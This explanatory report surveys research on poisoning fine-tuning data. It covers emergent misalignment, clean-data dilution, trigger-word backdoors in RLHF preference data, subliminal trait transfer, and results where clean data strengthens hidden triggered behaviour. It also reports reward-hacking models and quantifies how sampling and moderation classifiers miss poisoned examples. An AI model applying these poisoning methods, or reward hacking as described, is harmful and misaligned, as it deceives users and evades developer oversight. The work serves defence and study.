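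Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in four domains, using files of 6,000 examples. They report noticeable moral misalignment in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and none in code at any fraction. The paper is hard to rely on, because its discussion section claims a tenfold rise in misaligned outputs at just 10–25% wrong data. They also tested at temperature 0, where the model always gives its most likely answer, so the test could easily miss misbehaviour that occurs in a few percent of answers. This may be why their threshold for health advice is so much higher than OpenAI's.

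Dilution doesn't always help this much. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) mixed bad financial, medical and sports advice with unrelated chat data, and the misbehaviour persisted, falling only slightly for some kinds of advice. Two files with the same fraction of wrong examples can also have quite different effects, depending on which wrong examples they contain. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the wrong examples lowered the misalignment rate by five percentage points or raised it by ten, depending on which ones were removed.

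### Five percent clean data

Much less clean data can be enough if it is a different kind of data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 wrong examples plus about 270 (5% more) from a general collection of harmless requests with good answers. They tested the model on general questions and on new questions from the domain of the wrong examples.

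| Wrong examples | General questions: misaligned, no clean data | General questions: misaligned, 5% added | Same domain: misaligned, no clean data | Same domain: misaligned, 5% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 51.6% | 51.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.3% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 4.4% | 51.7% | 52.0% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.4% | 16.8% | 17.2% |

The clean examples removed 78–95% of the general misbehaviour but had almost no effect on the bad answers the model had learned directly. The model trained on legal advice would still give bad legal advice about as often as before, but its answers on other topics would rarely show a problem.

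What the clean examples taught the model must explain this result. The number of wrong examples stayed at 5,400, and their share of the file fell only from 100% to about 95%, too small a drop to account for it. The clean examples were good answers to a wide range of ordinary questions, much like the general questions in the test.

Each figure comes from a single run. An answer counts as misaligned only if it is also reasonably coherent, so a model could score better by giving more incoherent answers. On security advice, the share of incoherent answers rose from 19% to 26%. But when the original Qwen model wrote the clean answers, that share fell to 17% and only 0.6% of answers were misaligned, so incoherence is not the main reason for the improvement.

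Kaczér and colleagues also tried to choose the clean examples that would help most. They scored each one by

s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) ÷ (L_aligned + ε),

where each L is the average loss per token of the clean answer under that kind of model, and the small constant ε stops very low losses from distorting the score. A high score means that misaligned models find the answer much less likely than the original model does. The highest-scoring examples, with refusals left out, beat random ones on all four datasets. This fits the idea that clean data protects best when it trains the model against the unwanted behaviour. The evidence is thin, though, because with refusals left in, selection beat random choice on only two of the four.

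### Before, during or after the wrong examples

Clean data can also reduce misalignment after harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure-code examples and trained it on clean data for 35 more updates of four examples each. Secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, and correct health advice, which is from a different domain, reduced it to 0.5%.

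Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, similarly found that clean data reversed most of the misalignment in GPT-4.1. They first trained the model to express unpopular tastes in art, which raised its average score on four tests of misbehaviour from 0.03 to 0.49. Training it on a further 2,000 examples of correct advice or general knowledge lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08.

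Training on the clean examples first was less reliable. On Qwen2.5-32B, training on correct financial or medical advice before risky financial advice made the final model more misaligned than training on the risky advice alone. Tagade and colleagues also mixed clean data in during training, at shares from 1% to 33%, but this worked less well than mixing in GPT-4.1's own earlier answers to questions about itself.

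### Misbehaviour that returns in the right context

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional misalignment* that a model fine-tuned on harmful examples diluted with clean data may behave well on ordinary questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful examples.

The main test used training files that mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, with the share of insecure code ranging from 0 to 100%. The models then answered eight general questions, 100 times each, with and without an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, but it makes the question look a little like the coding requests in the training file.

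| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% misaligned | below 2.1% misaligned |
| Python-string instruction, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python-string instruction, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

On ordinary questions, making just 10% of the training data clean conversations nearly eliminated misbehaviour. With the coding instruction, however, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misbehaviour rate by less than three percentage points. Models trained on only 5% insecure code still misbehaved sometimes. On certain questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share grew further. This pattern held across six training runs at each of three shares, so it is unlikely to be noise.

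The conversations and the coding requests look nothing alike, which could make it easy for a model to learn separate behaviour for each. To see whether similar clean data would prevent this, the researchers wrote recipes in which every fish dish had a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training on files with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes, the models gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when GPT-4o had been trained with 20% poisonous recipes, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned if the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were misaligned for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. These rates are much lower than those for code. The experiments differed in both the form of the clean data and the kind of wrong data, so either could be responsible.

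Clean training reduced misalignment more when it followed the harmful examples than when it was mixed with them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Afterward, 0.41% of its answers (about ten of 2,400) were misaligned when the prompt included the coding instruction. They stress that this is ten times the rate without the instruction, and the original model's rate was zero. Even so, 0.41% is far below the 22.3% left by mixing, which suggests that a final round of clean training is the stronger remedy.

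These results also make Wang and colleagues' 75% threshold for code less reassuring, because their questions had no coding context. A Python-style prompt might have brought out misbehaviour below 75% insecure code. But it might not have, because their clean examples were also code, so the prompt would have resembled them as much as the insecure ones.

A model can confine its misbehaviour to one context without any clean data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs in which bad medical advice always appeared with a trigger. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, trained with no clean examples, misbehaved on 22.8% of triggered prompts and on none of the others. The highest proportion of benign data tested lowered the triggered rate only to 18.5%. So clean data may hide misbehaviour in some mixtures, but harmful examples alone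 can tie it to a context. In other experiments, clean data has made a triggered behaviour stronger.

### Backdoors in preference data

In the first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which one they prefer. In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied what happens if some of the people giving feedback are malicious. They took about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, added a trigger word to a fraction of the prompts, and reversed the preferences for those prompts so that the more harmful answer was labeled as preferred.

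The table shows results for Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of triggered test prompts on which the reward model scores the safer answer higher. A universal backdoor works on harmful prompts in general, including topics the model has not seen in training.

| Altered comparisons | Approximate number | Reward model accuracy with trigger | Universal backdoor in the language model |
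|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 1,280 | 38.2% | No |
| 4% | 1,700 | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 2,130 | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 4,250 | 27.2% | Yes |

The 212 comparisons with the trigger, 0.5% of the total, were enough to lower the reward model's accuracy to 42.5%, so it scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. Nearly all the other comparisons favored the harmless answer, but they didn't have the trigger, so the model could learn to favor harmful answers when the trigger was present and harmless ones when it wasn't.

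The language model was much harder to corrupt, probably because the attacker doesn't write the answers in the second stage. The model itself has to produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reward it, and with few triggered prompts it has few chances to do this. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that this kind of training tolerates wrong labels well because human raters often disagree. They did not test either explanation separately.

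The 5% threshold depends on the number of training epochs and the range of topics. With 3% altered comparisons, the backdoor took hold if the second stage ran for two epochs, or if the altered prompts all concerned one topic (murder), though the single-topic backdoor worked poorly on other subjects. The two-epoch backdoor was weaker than the one produced by 5% and a single epoch, despite more exposures to altered prompts (about 2,550 against 2,130). Rando and Tramèr infer that the fraction matters more than the number of altered prompts seen in training. But the experiment can't separate the fraction from the count, because the dataset size never changed and the 5% run also had more distinct altered prompts and a more thoroughly corrupted reward model.

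Rando and Tramèr got no universal backdoor when they used only supervised fine-tuning, even with 5% or 10% of the data altered. Souly and colleagues later used supervised fine-tuning with far fewer examples to produce a backdoor that worked on harmful questions generally, so the resistance in this table is weak evidence about how an ordinary fine-tuning service would behave.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

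Clean data can also weaken subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on the lists may then name the owl as its favourite animal. *Homeopathic Learning* found that adding unrelated instruction data weakened this kind of transfer, though it didn't always eliminate it.

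The effect is fragile even without dilution. In *Subliminal Steering*, the standard method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is usually absent when training adjusts all the weights but can be strong with LoRA. Clean data can much more easily prevent a student model from picking up a faint statistical pattern than counteract an example that openly shows the unwanted behaviour.

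### Why dilution helps in some cases

How directly the training examples show the behaviour seems to matter a great deal, as does whether the clean examples oppose it.

| Behaviour tested | Do the bad examples show it? | Do the clean examples oppose it? | Effect of clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests (Lee and colleagues) | Yes | No, they are everyday instructions | Almost none |
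| Bad answers in the trained domain (Kaczér and colleagues) | Yes | Hardly, they cover general topics | Almost none |
| Misbehaviour on general questions (Kaczér and colleagues) | No | Yes, they answer similar questions well | Large |
| Misbehaviour on code-like prompts (Dubiński and colleagues) | No | Only in a different context | Small |

On this reading, clean data works well for keeping a bad behavior from spreading to situations the clean examples cover, but poorly for removing it where the bad examples taught it. A customer's file with a few answers to harmful requests belongs in the first row, because book passages and invoices don't counteract those answers the way Qi and colleagues' safety examples do.

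Researchers have tested only parts of this account. The best-supported part is that context matters, because Dubiński and colleagues changed only the prompt and the misbehaviour came back. There is also good evidence that persona features drive emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, strengthened individual features in four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Tagade and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that the training breaks down the model's existing character without giving it a coherent evil one. Most of their misaligned models gave inconsistent answers when asked who they were, and training two open-weight models to confuse their own writing with another model's made the misalignment worse.

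Both explanations address why narrow training affects other behaviour, but neither predicts how much clean data is needed to prevent this. The table also compares results from different models, datasets and tests. Of the experiments here, only Kaczér and colleagues' measures both a directly taught behaviour and its spread in the same models, and it used a single amount of clean data for its main results.

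## When adding clean data makes a hidden behaviour stronger

Some training examples have no visible effect when a model trains on them alone, but create a backdoor when mixed with clean examples. Matt Clarke, Jan Dubiński and colleagues describe several cases in *Homeopathic Learning*, named after the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. They call an example poisoned if its prompt contains the trigger and its response comes from a source chosen to instil the hidden behaviour, though the response itself may look harmless. Here k is the number of poisoned examples.

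### German answers from lists of numbers

The main experiment uses subliminal learning. The team told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of five to ten integers, so the training data contained no German words, and ended up with 5,000 poisoned examples. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

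The team then trained fresh copies of Qwen3-8B for ten epochs and asked them everyday questions, such as "Tell me a short story." A copy trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone never answered in German, even when the user was called Michael. When the training data also included 100,000 clean lists, 72.0% of the answers to Michael were in German, while users with other names or no name still got no German answers. Both runs used the same poisoned examples, with 50,000 exposures to them in each run. The smaller Gemma-3-4b-it went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar test with 15,000 poisoned examples.

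The backdoor depends on the name. When the team removed the names from every example, the rate of German answers was 0% in all nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90% with the names present.

Adding 100,000 clean examples also makes training about 20 times longer, so the team checked whether the extra steps were responsible. They trained Qwen on the 5,000 poisoned examples for 8,210 steps, the same number as the largest mixture. The model saw each example about 210 times and still gave no German answers. With 100,000 different poisoned examples and nearly as many steps, no run exceeded 4.0% German answers, and these were about as common for unfamiliar names as for Michael. The team did not repeat these controls for intermediate amounts of clean data, so longer training could still explain part of the rise at those amounts.

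### A dose curve that rises and falls

With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was 0% when no examples were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were, and 0% when all were. In a second set of runs with newly generated data, the rate was 36.7% when 30% were poisoned and peaked at 46.0% when 35% were. The height and position of the peak are therefore uncertain, but the rise and fall appeared in both sets, and also with Spanish and French.

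These poisoned number lists look safest when no clean data is mixed in. A researcher who tested them that way, as Qi and colleagues and Lee and colleagues tested their own harmful examples, would conclude that they were harmless. Most of the dose curves in earlier experiments, by contrast, rise or level off, which makes a file of only harmful examples look like the worst case.

### Misaligned answers

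A chatbot that replies in German poses little danger, so the team also tested examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is scored instead of doing the task well. In one example, the user asks for a definition and promises a better score for a higher proportion of technical terms, and the assistant replies with little more than a string of keywords.

Each of these examples came with an inoculation prompt, which is a system prompt containing an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour. Developers use these prompts so that a model associates the behaviour with the request and behaves well when the request is absent. Here the prompt gave passing the grading script as the model's only goal. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to other tasks from the same collection, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Every file had 970 examples and every run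 took 40 steps.

| Training file | Misaligned answers, inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers, assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 970 poisoned | 6.7% | 3.2–5.9% |
| 194 poisoned, 776 clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The range in the table covers all the team's runs under the assistant prompt, at every poisoned fraction.

The mixture contained a fifth as many reward-hacking examples as the undiluted file, yet it more than doubled the rate of misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt. In one of the worst answers, the model told a worried relative that button batteries are safe for a child to swallow. Under a system prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but did not mention grading, the rate rose from 5.0% before training to 9.5% afterwards.

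The team reports the rate from each run's worst epoch, which inflates the results a little. Training on clean examples alone gave 5.4% measured the same way, so the inflation can't explain most of the increase to 15.7%. The three runs at each fraction used the same training file and differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how much the result depends on which examples the file contained.

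The effect was larger with number lists. The team trained a Qwen model to be misaligned only when the user was called Michael, then had it write lists for Michael and for other users. Students trained on 300,000 of the lists for Michael gave him misaligned answers 13.5% of the time. When the 300,000 lists were a mixture of those for Michael and those for other users, the rate peaked at 74.6%, and other users almost never got a misaligned answer. The peak fell to 33.6% when the original Qwen model wrote the clean lists instead.

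### Bird names and handwritten digits

Subliminal learning usually works only when the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it have the same starting weights. The reward-hacking answers came from an existing dataset, which suggests that the effect of clean data doesn't require the same starting weights. Two further experiments also suggest this.

In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed Michael asking for a bird species and receiving an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Trained on 600 of these alone, Qwen took on a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples that gave other users current bird names raised the rate to 71.9%. The judge model overcounted, as a human reviewer found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of a sample of the answers it had counted, but correcting for that would still leave a large increase.

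The other experiment used a small image classifier. The team added a white patch to 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They then tested the patch on 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which had always been correctly labelled in training. The classifier called 9.8% of these patched digits a 7. When training also included 9,000 ordinary digits from 0 to 4, that rose to 60.5%. The number of training steps was fixed, so the backdoor spread more widely even though the classifier trained on each poisoned digit only about 8 times instead of about 38.

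The same clean data that creates a behaviour on some inputs can restrict it on others. When the classifier was trained on the poisoned examples alone, it labelled 83.5% of the digits from 0 to 4 as a 7 even without the patch. Adding clean digits confined this error to patched digits.

### Which clean data has the effect

The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. The team kept the 194 reward-hacking examples and replaced the clean data with four public datasets:

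| Clean data | Misaligned answers, inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| Qwen's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 9.7% |
| CodeAlpaca (coding instructions) | 8.8% |
| Open-Platypus (science and logic questions) | 7.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.0% |

The rate with GSM8K was no higher than with reward-hacking examples alone. The rates for the four public datasets differ only slightly, so their exact order may be due to chance.

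In the German experiment, the rate was 0% when all the clean data came from Alpaca. Replacing only half of the 20,000 clean lists with Alpaca lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% when Qwen had written the Alpaca answers, and to 10.4% when the answers were the dataset's own. In the bird experiment, the strongest clean data gave modern names for the same species that the old names referred to.

A real customer's file might contain plenty of clean data that resembles the harmful examples. In a log of support conversations, for instance, the good and bad answers come from the same kind of work. The book passages in Bowen and colleagues' files, by contrast, look nothing like the harmful examples.

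### A regression model of the effect

In the poisoned examples, the name Michael always appears with the task of continuing a list of numbers, so these examples don't show whether the hidden German trait goes with the name or the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the trait, which rules out the task and leaves the name.

The team expresses this idea with a small regression. Each training example gets a score for how much of the trait its response carries, which averages θ for poisoned examples and 0 for clean ones. The model explains the score with two contributions, u from the task and v from the trigger. A poisoned example contains both, so its predicted score is u + v. A clean example contains only a version of the task, so its predicted score is √q × u, where q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. Leaving out random noise,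 training chooses u and v to minimise

k(θ − u − v)² + q(N − k)u² + au² + cv².

The first two terms are the squared errors on the k poisoned and N − k clean examples. The other two are penalties that keep the model close to its original behaviour. The constants a and c set the strength of these penalties, measured in examples, so a penalty of c works like c extra examples that contain the trigger but not the trait. The team assumes that a is much smaller than c. They reason that a model represents the whole task far more strongly than one name, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change than linking it to the name.

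At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to v and u are both zero, which gives

k(θ − u − v) = cv and k(θ − u − v) = (a + q(N − k))u.

The part of the trait that the model leaves unexplained, θ − u − v, is therefore cv ÷ k, and the task's contribution u is cv ÷ (a + q(N − k)). These two parts and v add up to θ. Dividing by v gives the share of the trait that the model assigns to the trigger, L = v ÷ θ:

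L = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + q(N − k))).

An everyday question from Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so only the trigger's share can affect the answer. The table shows L for 5,000 poisoned examples, using the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500.

| Clean examples | q = 1 (same kind) | q = 0.1 (loosely similar) | q = 0 (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
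| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

In the model, without clean data, the task accounts for 96% of the trait and the trigger for 3%. With 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the trigger accounts for 76% and the task for about 1%. The 76% is not comparable with the measured 72.0%, because the team did not fit the constants to the data and L is not a percentage of answers.

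Measurements inside two Qwen students broadly fit this account. The team compared the change in each student's internal state with the change that the German instruction causes in the original model. After training on 100,000 poisoned examples alone, a prompt from Michael moved the state about 14% as far towards German as the instruction did, and a prompt from someone else moved it about 7%. After training on 5,000 of those examples with 100,000 clean ones, the figures were about 82% and 4%.

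### Where the formula goes wrong

For a fixed dataset size and q = 1, L is largest when k = (N + a) ÷ 2. At N = 30,000, that is almost exactly half the file, but the measured peaks were at 30% and 35%. If the rate of German answers always rises with L, the two must peak at the same fraction, even if they aren't proportional. The peak in L generally falls at a fraction of about √q ÷ (1 + √q), so a lower q would move it to a smaller fraction. A peak at 30% would require a q of about 0.18, which seems low for clean prompts that differ from the poisoned ones only in the name.

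The position of the peak is a weak test of the formula, though, because L is 0.81 at 30% and only 0.83 at 50%. The formula does worse when nearly all the data is poisoned. In single-pass runs over a million examples, Qwen rarely answered in German when 95% or more of the data was poisoned, but the formula gives L = 0.97 at 95%. Training in those runs was close to unstable at high poisoned fractions, which may explain some of the mismatch.

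The formula also fails when there are very many poisoned examples. Without clean data, L can't exceed a ÷ (a + c), or about 0.03, yet Gemma always answered Michael in German after training on 200,000 poisoned examples alone. With the misaligned number lists, the rate fell from 70% for 4,743 poisoned examples in a file of 100,000 to 26% for 150,000 poisoned and 150,000 clean examples, even though L rose from 0.75 to 0.98. The regression may explain why clean data can strengthen a trigger, but it can't predict how strong the backdoor in a given file will be.

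The same reasoning suggests that putting a trigger on some clean examples too would weaken it. If m clean examples carry the trigger and there is unlimited similar clean data without it, minimising the same kind of sum gives L = k ÷ (k + m + c). With 5,000 poisoned examples, m = 5,000 lowers L from 0.77 to 0.43. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* similarly reports that training on examples without the unwanted trait under an inoculation prompt can weaken the link between that prompt and the trait.

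### Minimum counts and batch size

No amount of clean data makes the hidden behaviour strong if there are too few poisoned examples. When Qwen was trained with 100,000 clean lists, 0% of its answers were in German with 400 poisoned examples, 18.0% with 500 and 70.0% with 1,500. In the formula, L cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 + c/k), which is 0.25 for 500 poisoned examples and 0.77 for 5,000.

Too much clean data can also weaken the effect. With 500 poisoned examples and a batch size of 128, two runs with 25,000 clean lists peaked at 10% and 24%, while two with 200,000 peaked at 0% and 2%. Batches averaged 2.5 poisoned examples with the smaller dataset and 0.3 with the larger one. The team links the decline to having fewer than one poisoned example per batch. Runs with 100,000 clean lists and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 produced no German answers, although smaller batches mean more training steps.

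A provider can't rely on keeping harmful examples below one per batch to protect a model, because the same team found an exception. With 1,500 poisoned examples and 400,000 clean ones, or 0.48 poisoned examples per batch, the highest rate in each run was still between 42% and 62%.

Other experiments found effects at far lower densities. Bowen and colleagues' models learned harmful behaviour from files that averaged 0.02 to 0.08 harmful examples per batch. In Souly and colleagues' largest Llama files, 50 harmful examples averaged 0.016 per batch, and their fitted formula gives a success rate of about 85% for that case. Averaging one per batch would have required about 3,100 harmful examples, more than the 2,000 harmful questions they generated for the whole experiment.

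The kind of example may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this directly. A number list carries the German trait faintly, so the other examples in a batch could easily outweigh it, whereas an answer to a harmful question shows the behaviour openly.

The matching refusals in Souly and colleagues' files already provided a contrast, which may be why further clean data did not strengthen their backdoor.

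### Judging examples in isolation

Clean data can only strengthen a behaviour that the poisoned examples don't already teach fully. When the poisoned examples were risky financial advice, adding clean data left the misbehaviour on triggered prompts unchanged or made it only slightly stronger. Training on just 200 of those examples with an inoculation prompt made at least 44% of answers under the same prompt misaligned. Clean data mostly confined the misbehaviour to that prompt, as in conditional misalignment. Openly harmful answers probably behave more like the financial advice, since training on five of them removed nearly all of Llama's refusals. The tests in *Homeopathic Learning* didn't measure refusals, so it is unknown whether clean data could strengthen a weak effect on refusals.

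The evidence comes from two language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and one tiny image classifier. The team built the files so that every poisoned example had the trigger and no clean example did. Something similar could happen by accident if all the bad answers in a customer's log came from one product's chat template, but the experiments didn't measure how often real files have such a pattern. The training method matters too. In the German experiment with Gemma, the model never answered in German after training with plain gradient descent at any of three learning rates, but it usually did after training with AdamW, which adapts the size of the update for each weight.

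Even with these limits, the results show that a training example's effect can depend on what else is in the file. The same 5,000 number lists did nothing in one file and created a strong backdoor in another. Someone reading the lists would find only integers. A provider that set them aside as suspicious and trained a test model on them alone would see no German answers and might put them back. Per-example moderation has the same weakness because it checks each list separately from the rest of the file.

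Testing the model trained on the complete file avoids that mistake only if the test includes the trigger. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the model trained on the reward-hacking mixture gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, almost the same as before training. The team suggests removing or standardising features that reveal where an example came from, such as templates or tags, before combining data from different sources. Their runs without names support this, but they already knew which feature to remove, and they have not tested the method as a defence.

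## What sampling and per-example moderation can detect

Before training on a customer's file, a provider can have people read a random sample of it (sampling inspection) or run a harm classifier on every example (per-example moderation). Both methods work best when harmful examples are common, but a handful can be enough to do damage, so the provider may be looking for 20 examples among 100,000.

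### Reading a random sample

Suppose an auditor reads s examples drawn at random from a file of N. Any particular harmful example stays outside the sample with probability 1 − s/N. The auditor sees no harm only if all k harmful examples stay outside, and the probability of that is about

(1 − s/N)^k.

If a file of 5,000 examples contains 25 harmful ones, an auditor who reads 100 at random has about a 60% chance (0.98^25) of missing all of them. This formula treats the harmful examples as independent, which changes the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

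To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, set the formula equal to 0.05 and solve for s:

s = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)).

The expression in brackets is the share of the file that the auditor must read. It contains k but not N.

| Harmful examples | Share to read | N = 1,000 | N = 5,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 450 | 2,250 | 45,100 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 140 | 690 | 13,900 |
| 25 | 11.3% | 110 | 560 | 11,300 |
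| 100 | 3.0% | 30 | 150 | 2,950 |

If damage depended on the fraction of harmful examples, a sample of the same size would be enough for any file. About 600 random examples give a 95% chance of including at least one harmful example when 0.5% of the file is harmful. But if damage depends on the number of harmful examples, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, the auditor has to read the same share of every file to keep the same chance of detection. A sample of 600 is ample for a file with 25 harmful examples in 5,000, but it has only an 11% chance of including any of 20 harmful examples in 100,000.

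Finding no harmful examples in a sample is weak evidence that the file is clean. An auditor who reads 100 of 5,000 examples and finds none harmful can be 95% confident only that the file contains no more than about 148 harmful examples. Bowen and colleagues' most contaminated files had 100, so this result would not rule out contamination at that level.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they recognise a harmful example only 80% of the time, they need to read about 700 examples instead of 560. Even a successful inspection reveals that the dataset contains harmful examples without locating most of them, because a sample of 560 contains on average about three of the 25.

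Small files are much easier to audit. An auditor can read all 100 examples in a job the size of the one Lee and colleagues tested, and a random sample of 45 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the five harmful ones.

### One classifier on two files

A classifier is applied to every example, so its limits come from its errors. For illustration, suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Measured rates follow.

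| | 25 harmful in 5,000 | 20 harmful in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 22.5 | 18 |
| False flags | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 1.8% |
| Chance variation in false flags (one standard deviation) | 7 | 31 |

The larger file has 18 correct flags, but the number of false flags varies by more than that by chance. A provider that looked only at the total number of flags could not tell this file from a clean one.

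The total can still be informative in a small file. With a catch rate r and a false-flag rate a, the expected number of flags is rk + a(N − k), so a provider can estimate the harmful count as

k ≈ (flags − aN) ÷ (r − a).

This gives an estimate of 25 harmful examples, give or take 8, for the smaller file and 20, give or take 35, for the larger one. Both estimates assume that the provider knows the false-flag rate exactly. If the rate on this customer's data were 1.1% instead of 1%, the larger file would produce another 100 false flags, and its estimate would be 112 too high.

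Reading the flagged examples is much more useful than counting them. In the larger file, an auditor who reads all 1,018 flagged examples will see about 18 of the 20 harmful ones. An auditor sampling at random would have to read 13,900 examples for a good chance of seeing even one.

For half the flags in the larger file to be correct, the false-flag rate would have to be about 0.018%, or one clean example in 5,500.

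### How many harmful examples classifiers catch

Most tests of moderation classifiers use datasets in which harmful examples are common. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests them under conditions closer to those a provider faces. It mixes between 66 and 97 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, and has each classifier rank all the examples from most to least suspicious.

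They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve. At each point in a ranked list, recall is the share of all harmful examples found so far, and precision is the share of examples up to that point that are harmful. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the fraction of examples that are harmful, which here is less than 0.01.

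| Classifier | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.560 | 0.930 | 0.989 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.445 | 0.916 | 0.985 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 0.170 | 0.740 | 0.664 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.243 | 0.378 | 0.187 |

The columns are the sources of the unsafe examples. WildGuard and Llama Guard did very well on XSTest-Response and JailbreakBench, which researchers built as safety tests. They did much worse on ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations between users and a chatbot. A customer's log probably looks more like ToxicChat.

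Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, used a larger file, with about 41,600 clean conversations, and counted how many unsafe examples each classifier placed in its top 100. They describe the unsafe share as below 0.025%, but their counts give about 0.2%. WildGuard found 89% of the XSTest-Response examples and 47% of the ToxicChat ones. Llama Guard found 86% and 34%, and OpenAI's moderation tool found 29% and 16%.

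With a cut-off at the top 100, WildGuard wrongly flags only about 0.1% of the clean examples. On XSTest-Response, it therefore matched the illustrative catch rate with a tenth of the false flags. At those rates, the file of 100,000 would produce 18 correct flags and about 100 false ones, which an auditor could read in a day. However, UltraChat had already been heavily filtered, so it contained little that might be wrongly flagged. WildGuard's developers also released XSTest-Response, and Pan and colleagues attribute the classifiers' success on it partly to its similarity to their training data.

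Other measurements fall between the two extremes. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that WildGuard caught an average of 72% of harmful responses across five public tests, while Llama Guard 3 caught 54% and its successor, Llama Guard 4, caught 53%. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) tested five moderation methods on 1,500 harmful questions intended for fine-tuning files. The best, GPT-4o, removed 1,108, or 74%. The 392 it missed are nearly four times the number of harmful examples in Bowen and colleagues' most contaminated files.

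### How many clean examples they flag

False-flag rates vary with the customer's field and the classifier. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a moderator that works from a language model's internal states. It flagged 3–6% of the everyday instructions in Alpaca, depending on the underlying model, but no prompts from a coding set or a mathematics set. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that a small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, while ShieldGemma flagged 1.3%. Both caught more than 98% of the harmful ones. At those rates, a hospital with 5,000 clean examples might get 320 false flags from the Llama Guard model and 65 from ShieldGemma.

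A classifier can flag many examples without finding the harmful ones. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.75% of an ordinary Nvidia dataset. The researchers built a test file from that dataset in which 1% of the examples were planted, and none of the flagged examples were planted.

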